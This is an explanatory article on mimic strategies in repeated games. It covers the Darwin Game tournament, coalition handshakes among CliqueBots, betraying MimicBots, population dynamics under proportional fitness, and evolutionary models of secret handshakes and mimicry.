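# Mimic strategies in repeated games: programs that pass as cooperators, and how they can be detected

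## The repeated game and the programs that play it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, a mimic strategy passes the test that cooperators use to recognise members of their group, then breaks the rest of the group's agreement. The mimic collects what members give each other without giving the same in return. The name MimicBot comes from accounts of the Darwin Game, a tournament in which computer programs play a repeated bargaining game and multiply according to their scores. Whether a mimic prospers there depends on why programs that meet for many turns cooperate, and on how their scores determine the number of copies they get.

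### The prisoner's dilemma and repetition

The usual model of a conflict between private gain and cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation around 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that later tournaments made standard, they score as follows, the first player's points standing first:

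| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

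Repetition lets a player respond to a defection later, but how much this helps depends on what the players know about when the game ends. Suppose they know the game lasts exactly 100 turns. Neither can respond to a defection on turn 100, so both defect. Their choices on turn 99 then can't affect turn 100, so they defect on turn 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real people instead play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except near the end.

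The argument fails when the players do not know which turn will be the last. Let *p* be the chance, after every turn, that another turn follows, and take an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Cooperating throughout brings 3 points a turn, an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting from the start brings 5 points once and then 1 a turn, an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). The first total is at least as large as the second when *p* is one half or more. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, because the best reply to somebody who always defects is still to defect. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

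The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first turn and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, and many readers long took it for the best way to play. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the second tournament's 63 entries working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%.

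The field suited tit-for-tat because entrants knew the results of the first tournament and many wrote programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. On average, the programs cooperated on 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred at random, Borufsen's program came tenth and tit-for-tat finished below it. In a field of 272 programs, most of them newer, no original entry did better than sixteenth. A program's score depends on its opponents as well as on the program itself, which matters much more once scores determine the next opponents.

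It also matters whether a player can tell its opponents apart. In an interview for Nautilus, *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), the physicist Alexandre Morozov described simulated populations in which each player was equally likely to cooperate with every opponent. These populations collapsed into universal defection within about 500 generations. When Morozov and Alexander Feigel let players cooperate with some opponents and cheat others, cooperation emerged. According to their paper, *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent specific responses* (2026), this requires players to recognise the same opponent consistently over several encounters. The Darwin Game doesn't allow this, because its programs see only the moves of the current match, not their opponents' names or histories.

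### The rules of the Darwin Game

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had played the game in a college course on rational choice, published the rules on 15 November 2017, according to the forum archive GreaterWrong (2017). About thirty students entered. Each described a program to the professor, who coded it and put 100 copies into the pool, meaning all the copies present in a given round.

In every round, the professor's software paired the copies at random, and each pair played one match. A copy could face another copy of the same program or a copy of a different one. On each turn, both programs simultaneously submitted a whole number from 0 to 5. If the two numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number; otherwise, neither scored. Matches lasted 102 turns, but the entrants knew only that the number would be large, so nobody could plan an attack for the last turn.

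A program carried nothing from one match to the next. It had no record of earlier matches, did not know which round it was in, and could learn whether it faced a copy of itself only from the moves. After each round the points of all its copies together set its share of the next pool. The winner was the program with the most copies after 200 rounds. (A tournament in 2020 changed several of these rules and let programs read each other's source code.)

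Mowshowitz called this a variation on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a single turn is strictly a different game, which economists call the Nash demand game. The lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* trace it to a 1953 paper by the mathematician John Nash. Two bargainers state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, each gets what they demanded. Otherwise, they get a disagreement outcome, which in the Darwin Game is zero for both.

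The difference affects anyone who wants to punish an attacker. If both players use only the moves 2 and 3, two 2s earn 2 points each, a 3 against a 2 earns 3 points for the player of the 3 and 2 for the other, and two 3s earn nothing. The best reply to a 3 is a 2. A player who answers defection with defection in the prisoner's dilemma gains a point by it, but a player who answers a 3 with a 3 here gives up 2 points to deny the opponent 3.

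*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) works through a version of the game with 10 units to divide and possible demands of 3, 5 and 7. Its three equilibria are the pairs of demands that add up to exactly 10, and in evolutionary models the even split is more likely to take over than the unequal ones. By contrast, the Darwin Game's five points do not divide evenly into whole numbers, so two programs can share the whole pot fairly only by taking turns with the larger share. In Mowshowitz's terms, a program cooperates when it alternates 2 and 3 in opposite phase to its opponent, so that each side averages 2.5 points a turn, or 255 over the match. It attacks when it plays 3 or more over half the time against an opponent willing not to, and folds when it plays 2 or less over half the time.

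Alternating requires that one side begin with 2 and the other with 3, and nobody has told them which. In repeated play the moves have to do the negotiating. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models an opponent who has asked for less than half: after a turn on which the demands fitted, it asks for more, and after a clash it stays roughly where it was. Two copies of one program cannot settle the matter like that, because identical code in identical positions produces identical moves. They need chance. Let each play 2 with probability *q* and 3 otherwise until their moves differ, and alternate from then on. A pair of 2s wastes 1 of the 5 points and a pair of 3s wastes all 5, so the expected joint loss is

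[*q*² + 5(1 − *q*)²] / [2*q*(1 − *q*)].

At *q* = ½ this comes to 3 points. The minimum is √5, about 2.24 points, at *q* ≈ 0.69. Mowshowitz chose one half because he expected other people's programs to open with 2 more often than 3, but later thought the choice was probably a mistake. The difference is small, about 0.15% of the 510 points available in a match, but it recurs in every round.

### The types of program

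Before the tournament Mowshowitz sorted the entries he expected into types. Their replies to an opponent who plays 3 on every turn separate most of them:

| Program | Reply to constant 3s | Its points per turn | Opponent's points per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackBot | Goes on playing 3 | 0 | 0 |
| BullyBot | Plays 3 for a while, then gives up the attack | 0 while it attacks | 0 while it attacks |
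| DefenseBot | Plays 3 to avoid being outscored | About 0 | About 0 |
| EquityBot | Gives way on some turns, for instance by alternating 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| FoldBot | Settles on 2 | 2 | 3 |

AttackBot and DefenseBot look the same in this table, but when the opponent offers to alternate, DefenseBot accepts and AttackBot keeps playing 3. Mowshowitz also expected some CarefulBots, which cooperate but punish attackers harshly, and a number of GoofBots, which would do something odd and be eliminated early.

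EquityBot lets an attacker outscore it, but the attacker still earns less than it would have by cooperating. If EquityBot plays 2 on a fraction *f* of the turns and 3 on the others, it averages 2*f* points a turn, and an attacker that always plays 3 averages 3*f*. Cooperation would have brought the attacker 2.5, so attacking leaves it worse off as long as *f* is below five sixths, while EquityBot still scores some points. Mowshowitz submitted a program of this type, which alternated 2 and 3 even against constant 3s and so left the opponent free to start cooperating on any turn.

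### How points become copies

The rule for the next pool is the one that evolutionary game theorists call proportional fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes it as

*p*ᵢ* = *p*ᵢ (*V*ᵢ / *V*),

where *p*ᵢ is a program's present share, *V*ᵢ its average score, *V* the average score of the whole pool and *p*ᵢ* the new share. A program grows if it scores above the average of the pool and shrinks if it scores below.

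In a pool of 20% AttackBots, 40% FoldBots and 40% DefenseBots, suppose the AttackBots are the crudest kind, which play 3 against everyone, including each other. The scores below leave out the few turns that programs spend coordinating. An AttackBot scores 3 against FoldBots and nothing against the rest, so it averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A FoldBot gets 2 against attackers and 2.5 against everyone else, so it averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.4. A DefenseBot gets nothing against attackers and 2.5 against everyone else, so it averages 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The pool as a whole averages 2.

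| Program | Share now | Points per turn | Share in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackBot | 20% | 1.2 | 12% |
| FoldBot | 40% | 2.4 | 48% |
| DefenseBot | 40% | 2.0 | 40% |

The attackers decline, and the FoldBots do best. The DefenseBots gain nothing, even though their refusal to yield is why attackers score so poorly. Mowshowitz saw FoldBots as free riders, since they give attackers points and rely on other cooperators to deny them points. In the next round an AttackBot would average 1.44 points instead of 1.2, because it would meet more FoldBots.

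Attackers that can recognise and cooperate with their own kind outscore FoldBots whenever DefenseBots make up less than a sixth of a pool containing these three types. So an attacker can do poorly at the start, as long as it lasts until the FoldBots have crowded out the programs that resist it.

However, a program cannot ignore its early score and prepare only for the end. One that scores 10% above average for ten rounds multiplies its share by about 2.6, while one that scores 10% below keeps about a third of its share. A larger share also means more matches against its own copies, in which a well-built program scores nearly 2.5 points a turn. With thirty programs in the pool, the extra point that an attacker takes from a FoldBot harms the FoldBot little compared with the 2 points it would lose by fighting. Folding is a good reply to an opponent that other programs will soon eliminate.

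With two programs left, that extra point is decisive. Suppose both score 2.5 against their own copies. When an attacker meets a FoldBot, it gets 3 and the FoldBot gets 2. The attacker therefore averages half a point more than the FoldBot whatever their shares of the pool, and the FoldBot loses even if it starts with 99% of the copies. A DefenseBot, which gives the attacker no points and earns none from it, wins if it holds more than half of the pool. An EquityBot that alternates 2 and 3 needs more than 60%. Mowshowitz knew that choosing EquityBot raised the share he would need at the end, but accepted this because it would collect more points earlier.

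These figures hold for an attacker that cooperates with its own copies. An attacker that always plays 3 scores nothing against itself, and even in a pool where all the others are FoldBots, its share stops growing at a fifth of the total. Mowshowitz therefore wrote an exception into his program. If an opponent opened without a recognisable signal and kept playing 3 for long enough, the program would fold and take 2 points a turn, since such an opponent could not win the endgame.

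## How a group recognises its members, and how a mimic profits

Mowshowitz wrote his exception for attackers that opened without a signal, and did not know that a large group of his classmates had agreed on one.

### The 2001 tournament

The class played the Darwin Game in 2001 as the last contest for the Golden Shark, a prize for the best overall results in the course's games. A student named David led the standings, with Mowshowitz second. David used the class mailing list to form a coalition whose members promised to submit the same kind of program. Each program opened every match with 2, 0, 2. If its opponent did the same, the two programs used random moves to decide which would start with the larger share, and then cooperated. Otherwise, it played 3 on every remaining turn.

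An agreed opening of this kind is called a handshake. A CliqueBot is a program that cooperates with any program that gives the handshake and attacks all others, which are called outsiders. If enough students kept the promise, CliqueBots would earn 2.5 points a turn from each other while outsiders would earn at most 2 from them, and eventually only the coalition would remain in the pool.

Three members broke the promise, David among them. Their programs gave the handshake and cooperated with CliqueBots, but cooperated with outsiders too. Mowshowitz calls them MimicBots. (In contests where programs read each other's source code, the same name belongs to a different program.) Every program started with 100 copies, and after the first round the scoreboard looked roughly like this:

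| Programs | Copies after one round |
|---|---|
| The three mimics | 130 |
| Mowshowitz's EquityBot and one other program | 109 |
| The loyal CliqueBots | 98 |
| The rest | Fewer, with a program that always played 3 doing especially badly |

Mowshowitz published these numbers from memory sixteen years later and never saw the mimics' exact programs, but we can use them to guess the coalition's size. His EquityBot and the mimics probably did about equally well against most opponents, but against a loyal CliqueBot a mimic earned 2.5 points a turn and EquityBot earned about 1. If the mimics averaged close to 2.5 overall, the gap between 130 and 109 copies corresponds to about 0.4 points a turn. Loyal CliqueBots would then have made up about 27% of the pool, or eight of the thirty programs.

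The CliqueBots lost copies slowly at first and then faster. The professor, commenting as the game ran, called them the mimics' "packed lunch". The attackers, the oddities and the DefenseBots, which earned nothing from CliqueBots, disappeared in the same stage. The surviving programs all cooperated with one another, and soon the three mimics and Mowshowitz's EquityBot held the entire pool.

Mowshowitz thought he had won, because the mimics still spent three turns of every match on a now-useless handshake. But his share slowly shrank until the game ended. He suspects a bug, or a small advantage that the others gained in the opening turns, when his program let them score slightly more in order to reach cooperation quickly. David's program, the least efficient of the four, finished fourth, and Mowshowitz won the Golden Shark.

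### The cost of a handshake

When two members both play 2, 0, 2, each scores 4 points. Three turns of cooperation would have earned each of them 7.5, so the handshake loses a member 3.5 of the 255 points it could earn in the match, or 1.4%. The members must then still negotiate at random over who starts with the 3. If a program scored 1.4% less than a rival in every round, its share relative to that rival would halve in fifty rounds. Mowshowitz had good reason to expect a win, and whatever lost him the endgame must have outweighed this advantage.

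The 0 in the middle makes the signal hard to give by accident, because most outsiders play only 2s and 3s. With six possible moves, there are also 216 possible three-move openings. One commenter on Mowshowitz's account proposed 2, 1, 2, which would have given each member 5 points instead of 4, though other programs might have played it by chance. Mowshowitz preferred 2, 5, 2 and thought that this change alone might have saved the coalition. Members score the same with it as with 2, 0, 2, because two 5s earn nothing, just as two 0s do. But it is better against outsiders, because a 0 on the second turn lets an outsider score the number it plays, usually 2 or 3, while a 5 gives it nothing.

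The length of a handshake involves a similar choice. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) studied the openings used by their University of Southampton team, which won two competitions in the prisoner's dilemma, in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Each move has two options, so an opening of *L* moves can take 2^*L* forms. A longer opening is harder for strangers to match by luck, but it uses up turns that members could have spent profiting from each other. In simulated matches of 200 turns, the best length was about seven moves, or 3.5% of the match. The coalition's three-move handshake took up 2.9% of its matches.

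When one move in ten went wrong at random, a three-move opening worked best, but two members still recognised each other only 53% of the time. Rogers and colleagues raised that to 89% with a fifteen-move opening built on an error-correcting code, which lets the receiver reconstruct a message after a few of its symbols have changed. The Darwin Game had no such errors, so members always recognised each other. But a correct opening proves only that a program's author knew the sequence, not how the program will treat anyone else.

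### When mimicry pays

In this example, the pool contains four types of program. The table shows the points per turn that the program on the left earns from each opponent, excluding the opening turns.

| | CliqueBot | Mimic | FoldBot | DefenseBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Mimic** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **FoldBot** | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **DefenseBot** | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

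A mimic and a CliqueBot earn the same from each other and from their own kind, so only the outsiders separate them. Let *f* be the share of FoldBots in the pool and *d* the share of DefenseBots. By cooperating with DefenseBots the mimic gains 2.5 points a turn that the CliqueBot forgoes, and by cooperating with FoldBots it gives up half a point that the CliqueBot takes. Its advantage is

2.5*d* − 0.5*f*,

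which is positive whenever *d* is greater than *f*/5. One DefenseBot for every five FoldBots is enough to cancel the profit from attacking, and any more make the promise to attack outsiders a cost to whoever keeps it.

In a pool with 31% FoldBots and 41% DefenseBots, a mimic earns 2.5 points a turn and a CliqueBot earns 1.63. Mowshowitz had not known about the coalition, but once he did, the betrayal did not surprise him. A student who wanted to win would see that giving the handshake and then cooperating with everyone scored better. He thought the members might have reconsidered if somebody had pointed this out beforehand.

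Whether a mimic or a loyal CliqueBot scores higher can change during the tournament. CliqueBots give FoldBots 2 points a turn and DefenseBots nothing, so the ratio of FoldBots to DefenseBots rises in every round in which CliqueBots are present. The mimic scores higher until that ratio passes five to one. After that, any loyal CliqueBots that remain score higher, because they take an extra half point from FoldBots that the mimic does not.

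### Critical mass

Whether any are left depends on how many there were at the start. Let *c* be the share of CliqueBots. In a pool without mimics, CliqueBots, like other attackers that recognise their own kind, outscore FoldBots only while DefenseBots make up less than a sixth of the pool, that is, while *c* + *f* > 5*d*. Pools of programs that people designed themselves rarely have so few DefenseBots.

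Growth is an easier standard, since for that CliqueBots need only beat the average of the pool. The only pairings that waste points are those between a CliqueBot and a DefenseBot. They make up 2*cd* of all pairings, and each side loses 2.5 points a turn in them, so the average for the pool is 2.5 − 5*cd*. A CliqueBot averages 2.5 + 0.5*f* − 2.5*d*. Its share therefore grows when

*f* > 5*d*(1 − 2*c*).

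Without any FoldBots, the coalition needs half of the pool before it grows. If FoldBots and DefenseBots are equally common, it needs 40%.

A coalition below that size can still win, because its attacks change the mix of outsiders. Take a pool of 28% CliqueBots, 31% FoldBots and 41% DefenseBots, and apply the rule for the next pool again and again:

| Rounds played | CliqueBots | FoldBots | DefenseBots |
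|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 57.7% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 69.4% | 22.3% |
| 15 | 7.3% | 75.3% | 17.5% |
| 20 | 8.0% | 78.6% | 13.4% |
| 30 | 17.8% | 77.2% | 5.1% |
| 40 | 56.0% | 43.9% | 0.1% |

The CliqueBots lose almost three quarters of their share in the first fifteen rounds. By then the FoldBots have displaced so many DefenseBots that attacking becomes worthwhile, and twenty-five rounds later the CliqueBots hold more than half of the pool.

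A commenter on Mowshowitz's account simulated the same three types and found that a shift of one percentage point could change the outcome. The CliqueBots won when the starting population was 28% CliqueBots, 31% FoldBots and 41% DefenseBots, but lost with 30% FoldBots and 42% DefenseBots. When they started at 18%, they won with 46% FoldBots and 36% DefenseBots, but lost with 45% and 37%. The arithmetic above, which leaves out the opening, lowers the share of FoldBots that the CliqueBots need by one percentage point in both cases. At 28%, they still win with 30% FoldBots and lose with 29%, and at 18%, they win with 45% and lose with 44%. The difference is probably due to the turns that the commenter's programs spent settling into their final behaviour.

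Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, saw a similar dip when they scattered programs over a grid of 200 by 200 squares, where each played only its neighbours. A fifth of the squares held programs that opened with a five-move handshake and defected against everyone who did not return it. The rest played tit-for-tat. The handshake group shrank sharply while its members were isolated, then grew once some of them had formed clusters, and eventually drove out tit-for-tat. A cluster surrounded by tit-for-tat needed at least nine members to survive. The comparison with the Darwin Game is loose, because many members of the handshake group sacrificed their own scores to raise those of others in the group. But the grid gave a small coalition the chance to meet mostly its own members, which random pairing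 does not. A CliqueBot's opponents come from the whole pool, so its coalition has to make up a large share of that pool.

A team can be much smaller if it needs only one winner. The Southampton programs helped a designated leader by letting it exploit them, and attacked everyone else. When Rogers and colleagues put a leader and two ordinary members among eighteen competitors, with one move in ten going wrong, one of the three won 86% of the simulated tournaments. David's coalition could not use this strategy because each member wanted copies of its own program in the final pool.

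### What each mimic costs the others

A loyal CliqueBot still earns 2.5 points a turn against a mimic submitted by another member. But outsiders earn more against the mimic than they would against a CliqueBot. A DefenseBot gets 2.5 points a turn instead of 0, and a FoldBot gets 2.5 instead of 2. These extra points, together with the mimic's own gain, hurt loyal members by raising the average they have to beat.

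In the pool of 28%, 31% and 41%, each percentage point that switches from CliqueBot to mimic raises the average by 5*d*/100, or about 0.02 points a turn. That cuts each remaining CliqueBot's share in the next round by about 1%. The loss is small, but it recurs every round, and this pool is close to the tipping point. If three of the 28 percentage points switch, or about one member in nine, the remaining CliqueBots fall from 25% to 4.2% after ten rounds and never recover, while the mimics grow from 3% to 7.5%.

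Once the CliqueBots are gone, the mimics have little left to gain. Every remaining program in this simplified pool cooperates with every other and earns 2.5, so only small differences in efficiency still change the shares. The mimics' lead comes entirely from the earlier period, when CliqueBots and DefenseBots were scoring badly against each other. This matches the real tournament, where the three mimics gained most at the start and differences of a few points per match decided the rest of the game.

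Mowshowitz judged that with about two more loyal CliqueBots, the coalition would have grown steadily and wiped out everyone who did not give the handshake, so David's betrayal may have lost him the Golden Shark. The same could have happened if outsiders had folded more. Each outsider gained by playing more 2s against CliqueBots, but if many had done so, the coalition would have grown until it eliminated them. If there had been far fewer CliqueBots at the start, the mimics would have had no large early gain to make up for their handshake, and an efficient EquityBot or DefenseBot would probably have won.

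He also thought that mimics and CliqueBots could have won together, even after an early decline. This happens in a pool of thirty programs with eight CliqueBots, three mimics, eleven FoldBots and eight DefenseBots. The CliqueBots fall from 27% to 24% of the pool in three rounds, while the DefenseBots fall from 27% to 16%. The CliqueBots grow again from the fourth round, and eventually they and the mimics share the whole pool. With this many FoldBots, the coalition can survive three mimics. The coalition of 2001 apparently could not, and its members could not have known in advance which kind of pool they were in.

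### What makes a program a mimic

A program is a mimic of a group if it passes the test by which members recognise each other, members therefore treat it as they treat one another, and it breaks the group's agreement in at least one situation. David's program meets all three conditions. It gave 2, 0, 2, received 2.5 points a turn where an outsider would have faced constant 3s, and cooperated with outsiders it should have attacked.

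The definition does not require a mimic to treat outsiders kindly. Mowshowitz imagined subtler mimics that attack outsiders as agreed but cheat in the random negotiation after the handshake, to get the larger share first a little more often. A program that gives the handshake and then plays 3 against members would also be a mimic, though a clumsy one. In biology, a "green-beard" gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others who have it. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* describes "false-beard" individuals, which resemble the clumsy mimic because they display the label without helping.

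The definition also doesn't require a promise. An outsider who copied the sequence without agreeing to anything would have a program with the same effect on the pool as David's. Recognition can also happen by accident. In a 2005 competition, two low-scoring programs began to cooperate with opponents that kept defecting against them. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, first suspected that the programs belonged to the team of the winner, APavlov. They then found that their own entry, OmegaTitForTat, set off the same behaviour, although they hadn't designed it to. APavlov and OmegaTitForTat both tried to repair broken cooperation, and the moves they used apparently happened to match a trigger sequence. It remained unclear whether the two low-scoring programs belonged to anyone's team.

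Slany and Kienreich had prepared for such takeovers in their own team, whose ordinary members let a leader exploit them. They thought a single opening was too weak a safeguard, so leader and members repeated their recognition signal during the match, at intervals of 8 to 26 turns that the leader varied each time. The leader lost between 5 and 9 points with each repetition. The Southampton programs used a check that lost fewer points. After the opening, an ordinary member that had recognised its partner as another ordinary member defected if that partner stopped cooperating.

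The value of checking a partner's moves after the opening shows up in simulations from *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017), in which 164 programs competed in pairs for control of small populations. Two of the programs, Collective Strategy and Handshake, cooperate with opponents that match their opening. Collective Strategy defects permanently if the partner later defects, but Handshake does not. In populations of two, Collective Strategy took over in 67% of cases on average and Handshake in 62%.

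None of these checks would have caught David. They test whether a partner follows the agreement in the match being played, and his program did. It broke the agreement only in matches against outsiders, which no CliqueBot could observe. This is also the main reason the members could not retaliate.

### Whether a mimic is a defector

An ordinary defector attacks openly. If it always plays 3, its opponent can see this and respond from the second turn on. According to *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, almost all models of conditional cooperation assume that cheats defect openly and that other players can judge their behaviour accurately. A mimic violates that assumption because it correctly reproduces the behaviour by which members judge it.

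A closer comparison is with second-order free riders, which *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) defines as cooperators who benefit from punishment without contributing to it. If some cooperators give up some of their own payoff to punish cheats and others do not, the others do better and, as *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains, gradually displace the punishers until the cheats can return. David's program likewise left the sacrifice to others and gained from the result. Unlike these free riders, however, it had to pass as a CliqueBot to avoid attack. Second-order free riders need no disguise because nobody makes cooperation with them depend on whether they punish. The coalition also attacked programs simply because their authors had not joined it, whereas punishers target cheats.

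The coalition's members had a strong case against David. The coalition was trying to raise its share of the pool, and to do that its members had to give up points by attacking DefenseBots. If every member had submitted a mimic, each would have scored more points, but so would the outsiders, and the coalition's share would not have grown. David defected in a prisoner's dilemma within the group. Each member did best by leaving the attack to the others, but if enough members did that, the attack failed.

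The intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game used in experiments, has this structure. Each player decides whether to contribute to their group's effort, and contributing lowers the player's own payoff, helps their group and harms a rival group. As *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* explains, each group does best when all its members contribute, but the two groups together do best when nobody does. A player who holds back is therefore a defector by their group's standard, but is doing what every player should do by the standard of the two groups together.

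To outsiders, David's program was one of the cooperators. It gave a DefenseBot 2.5 points a turn, whereas a CliqueBot gave a DefenseBot nothing. It also took nothing from its fellow members. Microbiologists have criteria for cheating in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather to form spores. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* defines a defector as a strain that produces fewer spores than normal when it lives only among its own kind. A strain exploits others if it does better in a mixed population than it does alone, and a cheater is a defector that gains an advantage over others by exploiting them. If we ignore the handshake, a pool of only mimics would score 2.5 points a turn, as would a pool of only CliqueBots, so a mimic is not a defector by these criteria. It still scores 2.5 among CliqueBots and outsiders, so it does not exploit them either.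 It gets ahead only because the programs around it score less.

The disagreement arises because the coalition's agreement combined helping members with harming outsiders, and either can exist without the other. In people, the two are at least partly separate. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) asked participants to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member of their group and a member of a rival one. The two measures were only moderately correlated. Among 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, each measure helped to predict who would pay to benefit their own side at the other's expense. Across all five studies, the most common type of response was generous to others and treated both groups alike. Being willing to help their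 group does not make such people willing to keep a promise to attack outsiders. David's motive was different, since he wanted to win, but his program also treated members and outsiders equally.

A group could try to close the gap by also requiring members to attack anyone who cooperates with outsiders. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) examines a similar rule in a game where players can read each other's strategies and choose whether to share with another player or take from them. Some strategies take from anyone who shares unconditionally, because such generosity also supports defectors. Others protect unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who takes from them. The two rules conflict. Under the first, David's program deserves punishment for supporting the coalition's targets, while under the second, the CliqueBots deserve it for attacking harmless programs. Both rules require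 knowing how an opponent treats third parties, which programs in the Darwin Game could not know.

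## Why secret signals are copied and replaced

David could copy the coalition's handshake because he had proposed the coalition himself. In evolutionary models, strategies change by random mutation, and those that score well become more common. Group signals and mimics also arise in these populations, without anyone planning them.

### Robson's secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson introduced the argument in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). It concerns games with more than one evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning a strategy that rare mutants cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. In one such game, hunters choose between stag and hare. Hunting hare earns 1 point whatever the partner does. Hunting stag earns 3 if the partner also hunts stag, and 0 otherwise. If everyone else hunts hare, a stag hunter earns 0, so the population stays at 1 point each, even though everyone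 would earn 3 if they all hunted stag.

Robson's mutant escapes this by sending a signal that does not lower its payoff and that the rest of the population ignores. It hunts hare with partners who do not signal and earns 1, the same as they do. When two signallers meet, both hunt stag and earn 3 each. The mutant never does worse than the others and sometimes does better, so its share grows until everyone hunts stag. Nobody would gain by copying the signal and then hunting hare, because they would earn 1 with a signaller instead of the 3 they would get by hunting stag.

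In the prisoner's dilemma, only the first half of this works. Defectors earn 1 from each other. A mutant that, like a CliqueBot, cooperates with signallers and defects against everyone else also earns 1 from defectors but earns 3 from its own kind, so it can spread. But a mimic that gives the signal and then defects earns 5 from a CliqueBot, while another CliqueBot would earn only 3.

Simulations show the same difference between the two games. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), signals and the responses to them evolved together. Cooperation became almost universal in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it survived without becoming dominant, and exploiters continued to take advantage of cooperators.

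### The cycle

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied what happens after the first mimics appear. Their mutants can send a signal before each play of the game, which lowers their payoff by *c*, and can base their move on whether the opponent sent the same signal. The table compares each wave of newcomers with the population it enters, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and random pairing. The newcomers' share is *h* if they are CliqueBots and *m* if they are mimics.

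| Population | Newcomers | Newcomer's points | Resident's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defectors | CliqueBots | 1 + 2*h* − *c* | 1 |
| CliqueBots | Mimics | 5 − 4*m* − *c* | 3 − 3*m* − *c* |
| Mimics | Silent defectors | 1 | 1 − *c* |
| Mimics | CliqueBots with a new signal | 1 + 2*h* − *c* | 1 − *c* |

CliqueBots do better than silent defectors when 2*h* is greater than *c*, where *h* is their share of the population and *c* is the number of points a player loses by signaling. If signaling loses no points, any share is enough. If it loses 0.02 points, CliqueBots need to be more than 1% of the population, because below that share too few players return the signal to make up for the loss.

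Mimics and CliqueBots both lose points by sending the signal, so that loss does not affect which does better. The mimic leads by 2 − *m* points, which is never less than 1. Mimics also take over much faster than CliqueBots do. If the signal loses no points and the next pool is chosen by the Darwin Game's rule, CliqueBots need about sixty rounds to grow from 1% to 99% of a population of defectors, since at first they hardly ever meet each other. Mimics need thirteen rounds to do the same among CliqueBots, because at first almost every opponent is a CliqueBot they can exploit.

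A population of mimics earns 1 − *c*, slightly less than the silent defectors earned at the start. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) describes how silent defectors can then return, because they don't spend *c* points on a signal that no longer helps. With *c* = 0.01, they take about 900 rounds to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. Once the mimics are gone, the old signal can work again.

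Wiseman and Yilankaya describe a different restart, in which CliqueBots arrive with a new signal. The old mimics do not send it, so the newcomers defect against them and cooperate with each other. Signalling lowers both sides' payoffs, so these CliqueBots, unlike the first ones, need no minimum share of the population to start growing. They spread until a mimic copies the new signal. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* draws a parallel with fashionable clothes, which can be a secret sign among a few people, who switch to something else once many others wear them.

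### How much of the time the population cooperates

According to Wiseman and Yilankaya's working paper, cooperation occurs half the time on average as the probability of mutation approaches zero. The abstract of the published version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001), says only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time". This weaker claim would hold even if cooperation occurred only a tenth of the time. Neither abstract gives a reason for the change.

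When mutations are very rare, the population spends almost all its time between takeovers. It therefore cooperates exactly half the time only if CliqueBots last as long before a mimic replaces them as defectors last before new CliqueBots replace them. If CliqueBots last three times as long as defectors, the population cooperates three quarters of the time.

The wait for a mimic to spread could be shorter than the wait for a new signal to spread, because a single mimic among CliqueBots profits from its first match, while a single CliqueBot among defectors has nobody to cooperate with and can multiply only by luck. But it could also be longer, because mimics may arise less often. If mutants pick their signals at random from a hundred possibilities, only one in a hundred picks the signal in use, while any of the other ninety-nine could start a new period of cooperation.

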